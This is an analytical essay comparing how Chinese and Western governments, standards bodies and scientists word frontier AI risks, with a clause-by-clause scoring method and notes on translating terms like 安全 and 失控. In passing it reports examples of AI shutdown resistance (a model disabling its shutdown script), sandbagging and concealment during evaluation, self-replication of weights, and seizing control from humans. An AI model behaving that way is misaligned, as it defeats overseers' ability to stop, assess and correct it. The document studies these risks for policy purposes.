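# Shared wording in Chinese and Western statements on frontier AI risk

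## The texts, who issued them and what force they have

Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and groups of scientists in China and in Western countries have published statements on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Their vocabulary has become more similar, and the same worries now appear in both Chinese and Western documents: that people could lose control of an AI system, that a system could copy itself or mislead its testers, and that it could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

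If Chinese and Western texts name the same dangers, whether they could support a single global prohibition depends at least as much on where the wording comes from as on the wording itself. A sentence in a president's speech commits different people from the same sentence in a technical guideline, and in an open letter from professors it may commit only those professors.

### Frontier AI, red lines and four dangers

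Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The closest thing to an agreed definition is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came out of a meeting that both China and the United States attended. The definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems whose abilities could cause harm. Because the threshold moves as models improve, a 2023 rule about frontier AI would apply to quite different systems in 2026.

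A red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that the parties agree must not occur, whatever its benefits. In ordinary risk management, by contrast, a developer may go ahead despite a harm if the gain is large enough.

Four dangers recur in the documents. One is autonomy, in the sense of a loss of control (失控 in Chinese), where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. A box in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guideline from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, gives an example from industry reports. A user tells a model to shut down, but the model rewrites or disables the shutdown script and continues its task.

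Self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself without a person's approval or help. For example, a model given access to a company's cloud account could copy its own weights (the file of numbers that defines the model) to another server and start running there. The documents often mention self-replication alongside recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of improvement speeds up the next.

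Deception of overseers means that a system misleads its developers, evaluators or regulators. In TC260's example, a model works out that it is being evaluated and, to get a more favourable result, does worse on purpose or hides what it has done. Fake videos and invented news that fool the public are a separate problem, though the same English and Chinese words can cover both.

Weapons assistance means that a system makes it materially easier to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An example would be a chatbot that gives someone with no laboratory training working instructions for growing a pathogen, then helps them when a step fails.

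### The texts in order of date

The oldest Chinese text in the comparison is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). President Xi Jinping announced it at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of states that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, held on 17 and 18 October 2023. The Initiative is addressed to all countries, and its list of proposals opens with "we would like to suggest the following". No other government appears as an author or signatory. China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document. Circulation only gives the text a UN document number. It involves no vote, so the Initiative remains a position declared by China.

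The Initiative had more effect inside China than its modest wording suggests. At TC260's meetings from 1 to 4 November 2023, Gao Lin proposed using it as a guiding framework for new standards. Gao was a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, recorded the proposal.

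The Bletchley Declaration dates from the same week. The official text lists 29 participants, 28 countries and the European Union, and adds that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The figure of "thirty countries" sometimes given counts the EU as a country and includes New Zealand. The participants took part as governments. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed to the declaration on 1 November. Of the main texts in this comparison, it is the only one that both the Chinese and American governments have agreed to, which is why it tends to be treated as so important.

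It is nonetheless a political declaration, not a treaty. Its operative verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". It repeatedly uses the qualifier "as appropriate", and the participants recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. It sets no deadlines and provides for no inspections or penalties. A day later, a smaller group went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on cooperation in this area, names ten countries, the EU and several AI companies, but not China.

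Among these texts, the phrase "red lines" first appears in a statement by scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and other researchers who sign joint statements as individuals. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with five prohibitions that cover replication and self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The signatories include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua University governance scholar Xue Lan, and people from Chinese companies, among them the chief executive of Zhipu AI.

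The statement calls on governments to act, but it binds nobody, including the signatories' employers. How close it came to official approval is a matter of interpretation. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from the organisers' side, says the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day and the officials expressed enthusiasm. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit support. That may be right, but officials can show polite interest without committing to anything, and no Chinese ministry put its name to the five red lines.

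Six months later TC260 published the first of its three frameworks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). According to its preface, the framework is meant to "implement" Xi's Initiative. It sorts the risks of AI into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and ends with advice for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. The lawyer Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, described it as helpful but non-binding guidance. A company that ignored it would break no rule unless another law covered the same conduct.

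Two texts followed in Shanghai within a few days of each other in July 2025. IDAIS met there from 22 to 25 July, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as local partners. Hinton, Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, took part. Their statement deals mainly with evidence that AI systems deceive the people who build them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety group, places the signing on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, the yearly event at which China presents its AI diplomacy. The status of the text is the same as in Beijing: individuals signed it, for governments and developers to read. (The series has gone on since. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* covers a fifth meeting, whose priorities were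 misuse in cyberspace and in biology.)

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (the "2025 Action Plan") on 26 July 2025. Most of its thirteen points are about development, infrastructure and access. Safety is the tenth point.

It is unclear who issued the action plan. The Ministry's page names the conference as publisher. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards institute, describes it as China's plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced and which builds on Xi's Initiative. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, an opinion piece in the state-owned *China Daily*, calls it "jointly initiated by China and global partners". But the Ministry's text doesn't list any partners, so it seems safest to read the plan as a Chinese government plan that invites others to join. It calls on "all parties" to act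 but does not bind them.

TC260 published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version adds a third class of risk, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. It also introduces five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, and rearranges its advice to follow a system's life cycle from development to use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also note a much fuller treatment of open-source models, a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI with human control at the top.

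According to the two Carnegie Endowment researchers, the committee published it with China's computer emergency response centre, and the acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, written for the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Lin (2025) goes further and credits "the Chinese government" with the draft.

The most recent version, Framework 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 issued it under the CAC's guidance, and specialist institutions, research institutes and companies helped to write it. Two of the institutions Xinhua names are research and technical bodies close to the CAC. The preface presents the document as a continuation of the two earlier versions, with the same approach of sorting risks and pairing them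 with technical and administrative measures. A good part of the document is an appendix on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Like its predecessors, the framework is published in Chinese and English in a single document, and it is guidance that carries no penalties.

The closest Western counterpart to the TC260 frameworks is the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office, which is part of the European Commission, chose independent experts as chairs, and they revised the text through several rounds of comment. A first consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354.

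The chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. It calls for them to identify, assess, mitigate and report risks throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is phrased in terms of what "signatories will" do. Under one measure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a signatory decides whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

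Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Code spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. No Chinese text in the comparison is backed by a statute in this way. American equivalents are more scattered. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy from a non-profit that tests frontier systems, relies mainly on the EU chapter and cites California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, as a parallel source of duties.

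### How much authority each text carries

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds copies of the Beijing red lines from IDAIS and the first framework from TC260, and labels both "enacted". That is probably good enough for a catalogue, but it gives the red lines, an open letter, the same status as the framework, a guideline from a state committee. Anyone who wants to know what China has committed itself to needs some ranking of the texts' force instead.

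Texts like these are usually ranked by the standing of whoever issued them: a leader's speech first, then a government plan, an intergovernmental declaration, guidance from a standards body and, last, a statement by scientists.

| Level | Texts | Who stands behind them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi's announcement of the Initiative, October 2023; Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | China's head of state and party leader | None directly; steers ministries and committees |
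| Government plan | 2025 Action Plan; plans of July 2026 | Chinese ministries, or the conference China hosts | None |
| Intergovernmental declaration | Bletchley Declaration | 29 countries and the EU | Political only |
| Standards-body guidance | Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | TC260, under CAC guidance | None, but source of later standards |
| Scientists' statement | IDAIS-Beijing, IDAIS-Shanghai | Individual signatories | None |
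| Outside the order | EU Code, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it | Voluntary, with the binding AI Act behind it |

The best argument for this order is that, in China, wording can be traced from texts higher in it to those lower down. Xi announced the Initiative in October 2023, a CAC official recommended it to TC260 two weeks later, and within a year the committee had published a framework to implement it.

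Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). In the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. Two months later, the fifth governing principle of TC260's Framework 3.0 listed the same four items in the same order, with the same ending about human control. The speech and the framework are therefore probably a single Chinese endorsement rather than two separate ones.

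A committee can revise its guidance every year, as TC260 has done each September, but a head of state who has told foreign leaders that AI must stay under human control would find it more awkward to retract that statement.

The most serious objection to this order is that the texts with higher standing are less precise. Speeches give little detail. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's 2026 address, identifies the address as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but questions whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. A red line needs a description exact enough for an engineer to test, and such descriptions are most likely to appear in the guidelines and the scientists' statements, near the bottom of the table.

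Legal consequences do not follow the order either. Sheehan and Singer stress that Framework 2.0 is not binding, and compare it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. But they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and other rules much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft map of the standards needed to implement it, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. So a text with no legal force may be a better guide than a ministry's plan to what Chinese developers will have to do in two years.

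Labelling is an easy case, however, because it fits the Party's long-standing interest in controlling what people read and requires little of developers. As far as these sources show, the passages on self-replication and deception have not yet moved from guidance to rule, and that step could well be slower where a rule would hold back a leading company.

Sheehan and Singer also ask whether the frameworks are diplomacy or domestic policy, which affects how far to believe them. The official English translations and the tie to Xi's Initiative suggest a foreign readership. So does the CAC's reference to governance that "transcends borders, sectors, and industries" in its statement on Framework 2.0, which Geopolitechs relays in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But TC260 launched the document at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the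 UN General Assembly met the following week, and China promoted something else there. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is at home, and their case is persuasive, mainly because of the standards that followed.

Texts at the "government plan" level also differ in how government departments were involved. China's central economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, jointly produced the cooperation plan unveiled in Shanghai in July 2026 with other departments, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). An ethics plan released the same day appeared only "under the joint guidance" of the industry ministry and unnamed "relevant parties", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Departments are responsible for a plan they issue, but it is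 less clear how far a ministry is responsible for one it has guided.

Whether any unilateral plan should rank above the Bletchley Declaration is also debatable. A Chinese plan is probably more useful for predicting what Chinese officials will do next. But for a prohibition meant to hold between states, weak wording that both China and the United States accepted may be worth more than stronger wording from China alone.

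The scientists at the bottom of the table are closer to power than it implies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, classes their meetings as "Track 2", or unofficial, diplomacy and says such dialogues have informed later official negotiations. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, who signed in Beijing, are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to Western AI safety institutes.

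Ranking the texts by the standing of whoever wrote them suits China better than it suits Europe. Outside experts wrote the EU Code, so it would rank low, but it is closer to enforceable law than any text above it. A fair comparison has to consider the issuer's seniority separately from the consequences of disobeying the text.

### Joint drafting, and what the international texts leave out

The signatures on the Beijing red lines show that prominent researchers in China, some of them in companies, were ready to publicly endorse the statement's prohibitions. They don't show that Chinese and Western thinking has converged, even if a Western policy paper has the same headings. According to FAR.AI's account, Chinese and Western scientists discussed the risks together for a day and arrived at one text, so the agreement between the Chinese and Western signatories is a result of how the statement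 was produced.

The Bletchley Declaration has the same defect as evidence of convergence, since its participants also agreed to a single text. It is still useful to someone who wants a treaty, because it shows that these governments could accept common wording, whether or not each would have chosen it independently. That independence matters for judging whether a state would keep to the rule after the meeting, once doing so has become burdensome.

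Texts that each side wrote separately are better evidence, and the TC260 frameworks and the EU Code make the most useful pair, though even they are not fully independent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association to a group of policy entrepreneurs who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and treated its creation as a case of international ideas spreading into a different political system. The examples of misbehaving models in TC260's Framework 3.0 come from industry reports, not the committee's own tests, so any similarity may partly reflect the same news. Borrowing doesn't make the Chinese wording insincere, since countries do hold to ideas they borrow. But when five documents share a phrase, the idea may have originated in only one of them.

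The comparison should also include what states tell their own publics and say about each other, because the tone can be very different from that of the statements governments and scientists address to the world. In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* gathered the Chinese reactions. *China Daily* described the calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, the *Global Times* described them as a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering".

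Guo spoke on 14 September, the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, which includes passages on systems that refuse to shut down. The next day he cited the framework approvingly and spoke of the need to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. A corpus of official frameworks would include Framework 3.0 but not his remarks of the 14th. His two positions are compatible, since someone can fear loss of control and still suspect a rival's motives for raising it, but a negotiator would need to know about both.

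*China Daily* publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so its editorials are a poor guide to what people in China hear. Domestic material can also point towards more concern, not less. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) includes an article by the minister of state security among its signs that Beijing takes the danger seriously. The gap exists on the Western side too. A reader who kept to joint declarations would miss the AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025, a few days before China released its own.

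*Promising Signals*, a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, is a selection of some of the most cooperative statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists, with speakers, dates and sources. The quotations are useful, and the title makes the basis for the selection clear. The memo does not include the September editorials, and someone using only those could compile a memo that gave the opposite impression.

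## How to compare the wording across two languages

A writer who chooses quotations freely can make Chinese and Western texts look similar or different. Applying the same fixed procedure to every passage, regardless of which side wrote it or how striking it sounds, makes this harder. The procedure requires only a spreadsheet with one row per clause.

### The procedure and the force scale

1. Split the text into clauses, so that each row holds one danger and one main verb. A sentence that lists four things an AI system might do becomes four rows. Headings get a row but no score, since a heading can name a danger that the text below it barely discusses.
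2. For each clause, write down the danger, the actor, the object, the verb and any threshold. The actor is whoever does the thing: an AI system, a developer, a government. The object is what the action affects, such as a model's own weights. The verb column includes any words that soften or harden it ("may", "should", "must not"). A threshold is a number, test or condition that would let an outsider tell whether the clause applies.
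3. Score the clause from 0 to 4 on the force scale below. A text's score for a danger is the highest score among its clauses on that danger.
4. Sort the rows by danger, put the two sides next to each other, and grade the overlap in meaning as strong, moderate or weak.

| Score | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the danger out | Framework 1.0's list of risks has no clause on AI systems that deceive their testers |
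| 1 | Names it as a risk | Framework 1.0 on AI that might try to seize control from humans |
| 2 | Calls for measures against it | Framework 1.0 on tracing the end use of AI systems, to keep them out of weapons manufacture |
| 3 | Calls it impermissible | The red lines that scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 |
| 4 | Calls it impermissible and gives a test or threshold | An invented clause: "No developer may release a model that copies its own weights in test X" |

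A clause needs more than a threshold to score 4. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", without giving a number. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Both clauses score 2 because systems above the threshold remain legal.

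A ban on something related doesn't earn a 3 either. Framework 1.0 calls for developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. This is close to a prohibition, but it applies to a kind of data, while the weapons assistance score is about what the finished model may do. It therefore counts as a measure and scores 2.

The overlap grade and the force scores should stay separate. Two governments can mean the same thing by self-replication while neither forbids it, and a negotiator would want to know both facts. "Strong overlap, 1 against 1" describes that case better than any combined score.

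### The closest existing study

The three grades of overlap come from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and finished their analysis that June. The government texts came from a database of digital policy and from a Chinese safety group's survey of the field. The 13 Chinese corporate documents were mostly white papers, while the American company texts were papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with their models. Researchers fluent in both languages worked from the originals.

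Siddiqui and his co-authors read each document line by line and tagged passages with an adapted version of the AGORA policy database's taxonomy. They allowed several tags on one passage and added a category for "dangerous capabilities". This gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. AGORA's editors instead tag whole documents. Their entry for TC260's Framework 1.0 has ten risk tags and eighteen tags for governance strategies, which shows only that the subjects come up somewhere in the text.

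They called the overlap on a subject strong if most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding it the same way, moderate if the material showed some shared understanding with important differences, and weak if most of the material pointed to different understandings or emphases.

The two countries agreed strongly on two of the eight risks tracked: poor reliability, and users not being told enough about the system they are dealing with. They agreed moderately on five (robustness, bias, interpretability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities) and weakly on privacy. They agreed less on what to do about the risks. Agreement was strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of stakeholders, moderate on matters such as model evaluations, adversarial testing and licensing, and weak on liability, risk assessments and disclosure.

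Dangerous capabilities are the category that matters for a red line on frontier AI, and their single grade of "moderate" covers very different findings. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although American texts raised the subject more often. One 2024 version of a Chinese standard for generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. There was some common ground on cyberattacks, since both sides worried about AI that writes malicious code. The researchers found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability. They found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human oversight, but far more discussion of these in the United States.

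Someone who quoted only the summary table could report moderate agreement on self-replication, when the underlying passages suggest it is closer to weak. Grading each danger separately prevents this, so step 4 sorts the rows by danger first.

The researchers also noticed that the two countries test for different things. The Biden order called for measuring how much an AI system adds to what someone trying to make a weapon could already do with the internet. The nearest Chinese equivalent was a benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, which tested models on hazardous chemicals as one of more than twenty items. CAICT filed the item under "content security", near gambling and pornography. Both approaches would catch a chatbot that recites a recipe for nerve gas, but only the American one would measure whether the recipe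 helped.

### How far to trust it

The study is careful, and it avoids the problem of joint drafting by leaving out international declarations. As a result, a negotiator cannot use it to find out which sentences both governments have already accepted. The Bletchley Declaration appears only as background.

The age of the corpus is now a bigger problem. TC260 published Framework 1.0 five months after the researchers collected the documents, so the corpus contains none of the three frameworks and none of the Chinese plans of 2025 and 2026. The finding on self-replication is best read as a baseline from early 2024. On the American side, 161 of the 189 quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which the second Trump administration rescinded after the study was complete. Siddiqui and his co-authors argue that American policy has more continuity than this suggests,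 in standards-setting and export controls for example, but they concede that the new administration avoids the vocabulary of "safety", which matters a great deal for a study of shared wording.

Other readers might have coded the passages differently. Two authors graded each case of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, and an editor checked samples of the coding. They chose not to calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders because they considered the work interpretive. That's defensible for a paper that suggests topics for dialogue, but a proposed prohibition will attract readers who want it to fail, and a formal measure would help defend the coding.

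Researchers usually measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people score 100 clauses and agree on 80, when chance alone would produce agreement on 50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, meaning they reached 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. The correction matters here because most clauses on frontier dangers will probably score 1 or 2, so two careless coders would often agree by luck. Weighted kappa also treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 1 and 4.

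### A second study, with a different answer on privacy

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng et al., 2024) catalogues risks from eight government policies (five Chinese, two from the EU, and the Biden order) and 16 company policies. Zeng and colleagues went through every line by hand, without language models, and identified 314 specific risks. They grouped these into 45 categories, then grouped those into 16, and those into four.

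They then looked for categories that appeared in the rules of all three jurisdictions. (The paper gives the number as seven but lists ten.) Privacy is among them, and they found that the agreement extended to the details, with all three covering unauthorised access to data, misuse and breaches. Siddiqui's team had graded privacy the weakest of their eight risks.

Both results could be right, because the studies asked different questions. The catalogue records whether a risk appears in each set of rules. Siddiqui and his co-authors asked whether the two countries understood and emphasised a risk in the same way, which is a stricter test. The studies also used different documents. Zeng's team included the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, while Siddiqui's team kept to AI-specific texts and acknowledged that this could miss agreement in related laws, such as China's Personal Information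 Protection Law.

The catalogue is less useful for frontier AI. It leaves out companies' responsible scaling policies, which say what dangerous capabilities would stop a release, because it was designed to collect prohibitions on users that could be compared with law. None of its ten shared categories is about weapons or self-replication. The Chinese rule behind "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems", a category that sounds relevant, concerns the use of generative AI in places like automated control systems and critical infrastructure. Such use can be dangerous without the AI resisting anyone.

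Zeng and colleagues warn that agreement on broad headings may hide a lack of agreement on specifics. In their company data, harassment is one of the most widely covered categories, yet no company's policy covers more than six of its 11 specific risks, which range from threats to doxxing. Statements that share the term "loss of control" can easily differ in the same way.

### Four translation problems

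Step 2 works only if the coder knows what the words mean. Several Chinese terms have no single English equivalent, and the choice of translation can change the result.

The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security". English writers on AI tend to use "safety" for harm that a system causes by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Chinese writers don't have to choose between the two, but translators into English do, and they choose differently. TC260 called its document a "Safety" framework in English, while the state news agency Xinhua reported it under the title *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). In the official English version, TC260 promises AI that is "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent", while China Daily (2024) has "secure, reliable, fair and transparent". Academic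 usage is also inconsistent. Two articles in the same Chinese engineering journal share two authors, but the English title of *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Security", while that of *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (Li, Qi and Fang) uses "Safety".

Nobody changed policy between those translations. A count of "safety" and "security" in English versions would therefore partly measure the translators' habits. It's better to enter 安全 in the spreadsheet untranslated and let the rest of the clause settle it: what is under threat, and from whom? Sometimes only one reading is possible, as in 意识形态安全, which has to be "ideological security". (That phrase is also a reminder that Chinese uses of 安全 can extend to political control of content.)

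可控 means "controllable". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the Chinese text of Xi's 2023 Initiative, lists four qualities that countries should keep improving (不断提升): safety, reliability, controllability (可控性) and fairness. This wording treats controllability as a matter of degree and doesn't specify whether users, developers or the state should have control. The CAC's statement on Framework 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, applies the word to an entire "development ecosystem". Neither passage amounts to a rule that people must be able to shut a model down. A clause with 可控 should count towards the danger of losing control of a model only if it makes clear who controls what, and a call for improvement scores 2 at most.

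失控, "loss of control", sounds more specific than it is. The Chinese word can describe a skidding car or a riot as well as an AI system that ignores instructions. The official English of Framework 1.0 is similarly ambiguous. In a passage about AI in finance, energy and transport, it uses "loss of control" next to "system performance degradation" and "interruption", and gives the causes as improper use or outside attack, so the term there refers to a malfunction. Checking the cause usually resolves the ambiguity. If people lose control because of what the system itself does, the clause belongs under autonomy.

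红线 is literally "red line", while 底线 is "bottom line", a minimum that has to hold. The two overlap in ordinary speech, but they can lead to different kinds of rule. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 2025), an article on "bottom-line design" for AI by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) and uses Chernobyl to illustrate an AI disaster. The institutions it proposes include safety thresholds, plans for the worst case, and redundancy so that one fault doesn't bring down the whole system. An engineer would recognise this as designing for failure. These measures prepare for an accident, whereas a red line forbids an action outright, so translating 底线 as "red line" could raise a clause from 2 to 3 without any change in the Chinese.

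Even the literal phrase "red line" may not express a prohibition. CAICT later renamed its "content security" category, which included hazardous chemicals, and the new name refers to bottom lines and red lines. The new name sounds much more like an international prohibition, but the category still concerned what a model says in reply to a question. "Red line" therefore scores only if the verb used with it forbids something.

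### When the official English is enough

TC260's own English text is the right source for what China has told foreigners, and a foreign diplomat can fairly hold China to it. It is also good enough for finding relevant clauses and seeing how a framework is organised.

The English translation isn't enough when the result depends on a single word. The coder should return to the Chinese whenever the score depends on a modal verb or a hedge, when a clause contains one of the four problem terms, or when it is unclear who has to act. The Chinese also takes priority if the question is what Chinese companies will do, since they will be reading that version. The coder should also check the Chinese when the English matches Western wording very closely. TC260's translators may have used the standard English phrase from AI safety research, which would make the two texts look more alike than the originals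 are.

Summaries cannot replace the text in either language. Geopolitechs, an otherwise helpful newsletter, attributes to Framework 1.0 the third type of risk, which TC260 added only in Framework 2.0. DataGuidance, a compliance service, says Framework 1.0 describes a self-aware AI "competing with humans for resources". The official text describes a contest for control, so that one changed noun would lead a reader to classify the clause under a different danger.

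### The "seize control" sentence, step by step

The most quoted sentence of Framework 1.0 is the last item in its list of risks, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In TC260's English version, the sentence lists five things AI might do as a result of its rapid development, the last of which is "attempting to seize control from humans".

China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, made its own translation of the Chinese sentence and kept close to its structure. Its version begins more cautiously, with "it is not ruled out that" AI could do the first four things. This is the usual English translation of 不排除, a stock hedge in Chinese official prose.

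Splitting the sentence gives five rows. The actor in every row is the AI system, and no row has a threshold.

| Official English | Independent translation | Danger | Object | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "autonomously acquiring external resources" | "independently acquire external resources" | Autonomy | Outside resources | 1 |
| "conducting self-replication" | "reproduce itself" | Self-replication | The system itself | 1 |
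| "become self-aware" | "generate self-awareness" | None of the four | None | Not scored |
| "seeking for external power" | "seek external power" | Autonomy | Outside power | 1 |
| "attempting to seize control from humans" | "seeking to compete with humans for control" | Autonomy | Control held by people | 1 |

The two versions give the same scores but use different verbs. The official English uses "seize", which suggests a takeover, while the other translation uses "compete", which suggests a struggle that people might win. The official English also drops the hedge. Both changes make the sentence more alarming to a foreign reader.

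A difference in structure may matter more. The official English lists five separate risks. In the independent translation, the word "risk" appears only at the end, attached to the competition for control, and the earlier items read like steps toward it. On that reading, the drafters worried about self-replication because it could lead to that competition. A model that copied itself to a second server and then did nothing would fall under the official English, but it is less clear that the Chinese sentence covers it.

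None of the rows seems to warrant a 2 rather than a 1. The sentence belongs to the group on ethical risks, which lists two technical measures. One is to filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The other is to have emergency controls on AI in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. A generous coder could argue for a 2 because emergency controls might help with a runaway system. But the measure applies to those sectors whatever goes wrong, and it would do nothing about a model that copied itself out of a research laboratory.

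For the last step, the American documents in the Siddiqui study can represent the Western side. They discuss autonomy, self-replication and evasion of oversight, and the American companies call for testing of dangerous capabilities, so the documents score a 2. The Chinese sentence names the same dangers and the same actor, but it adds self-awareness and includes no duty to test. The overlap is therefore moderate, with the Chinese sentence at 1 and the American documents at 2. This grade is provisional because a single sentence isn't enough to establish a country's views.

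### What a keyword count would have found

A quicker method is to search each text for terms such as "loss of control" and count the results. In the official English version of Framework 1.0, that phrase appears only once in the two chapters that list the risks and the technical measures, in a passage about malfunctions in finance, energy and transport. That is the wrong passage to compare. The search misses the relevant sentence, which is about seizing control, because it doesn't contain the phrase.

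Searching for "control" alone returns six hits, including "uncontrollable". Only the heading and the sentence under it are relevant. The other four come from the passages on malfunction, users' rights to control their data, export controls and emergency measures. The danger that AI safety researchers mean by the term took up one sentence at the end of a list, so someone comparing totals could overestimate how much attention TC260 gave it in 2024.

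The count is also misleading for deception. "Deceptive" occurs once in those chapters, describing a cause of data leaks, so a keyword table would mark deception as present. The clause-by-clause score is 0 because nothing in the chapters concerns a system that misleads its testers.

Searching for set phrases is a reasonable way to find clauses on weapons, because "nuclear, biological, and chemical" is a distinctive phrase with few other uses. Three passages contain it or a close variant, one naming the risk and two calling for measures. The search therefore finds the right passages, though the number of matches doesn't show that the text scores 2. Searches work poorly for clauses on autonomy or deception, because the same vocabulary is used for ordinary engineering and fraud.

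The same caution applies to change over time. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about loss of control in Framework 2.0. More hits than in the earlier version would be weak evidence of this, because Framework 2.0 is more detailed throughout. A clause that moved from 1 to 2, or one in which a developer replaced the AI system as the actor, would be better evidence.

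## What the texts say about autonomy and human control

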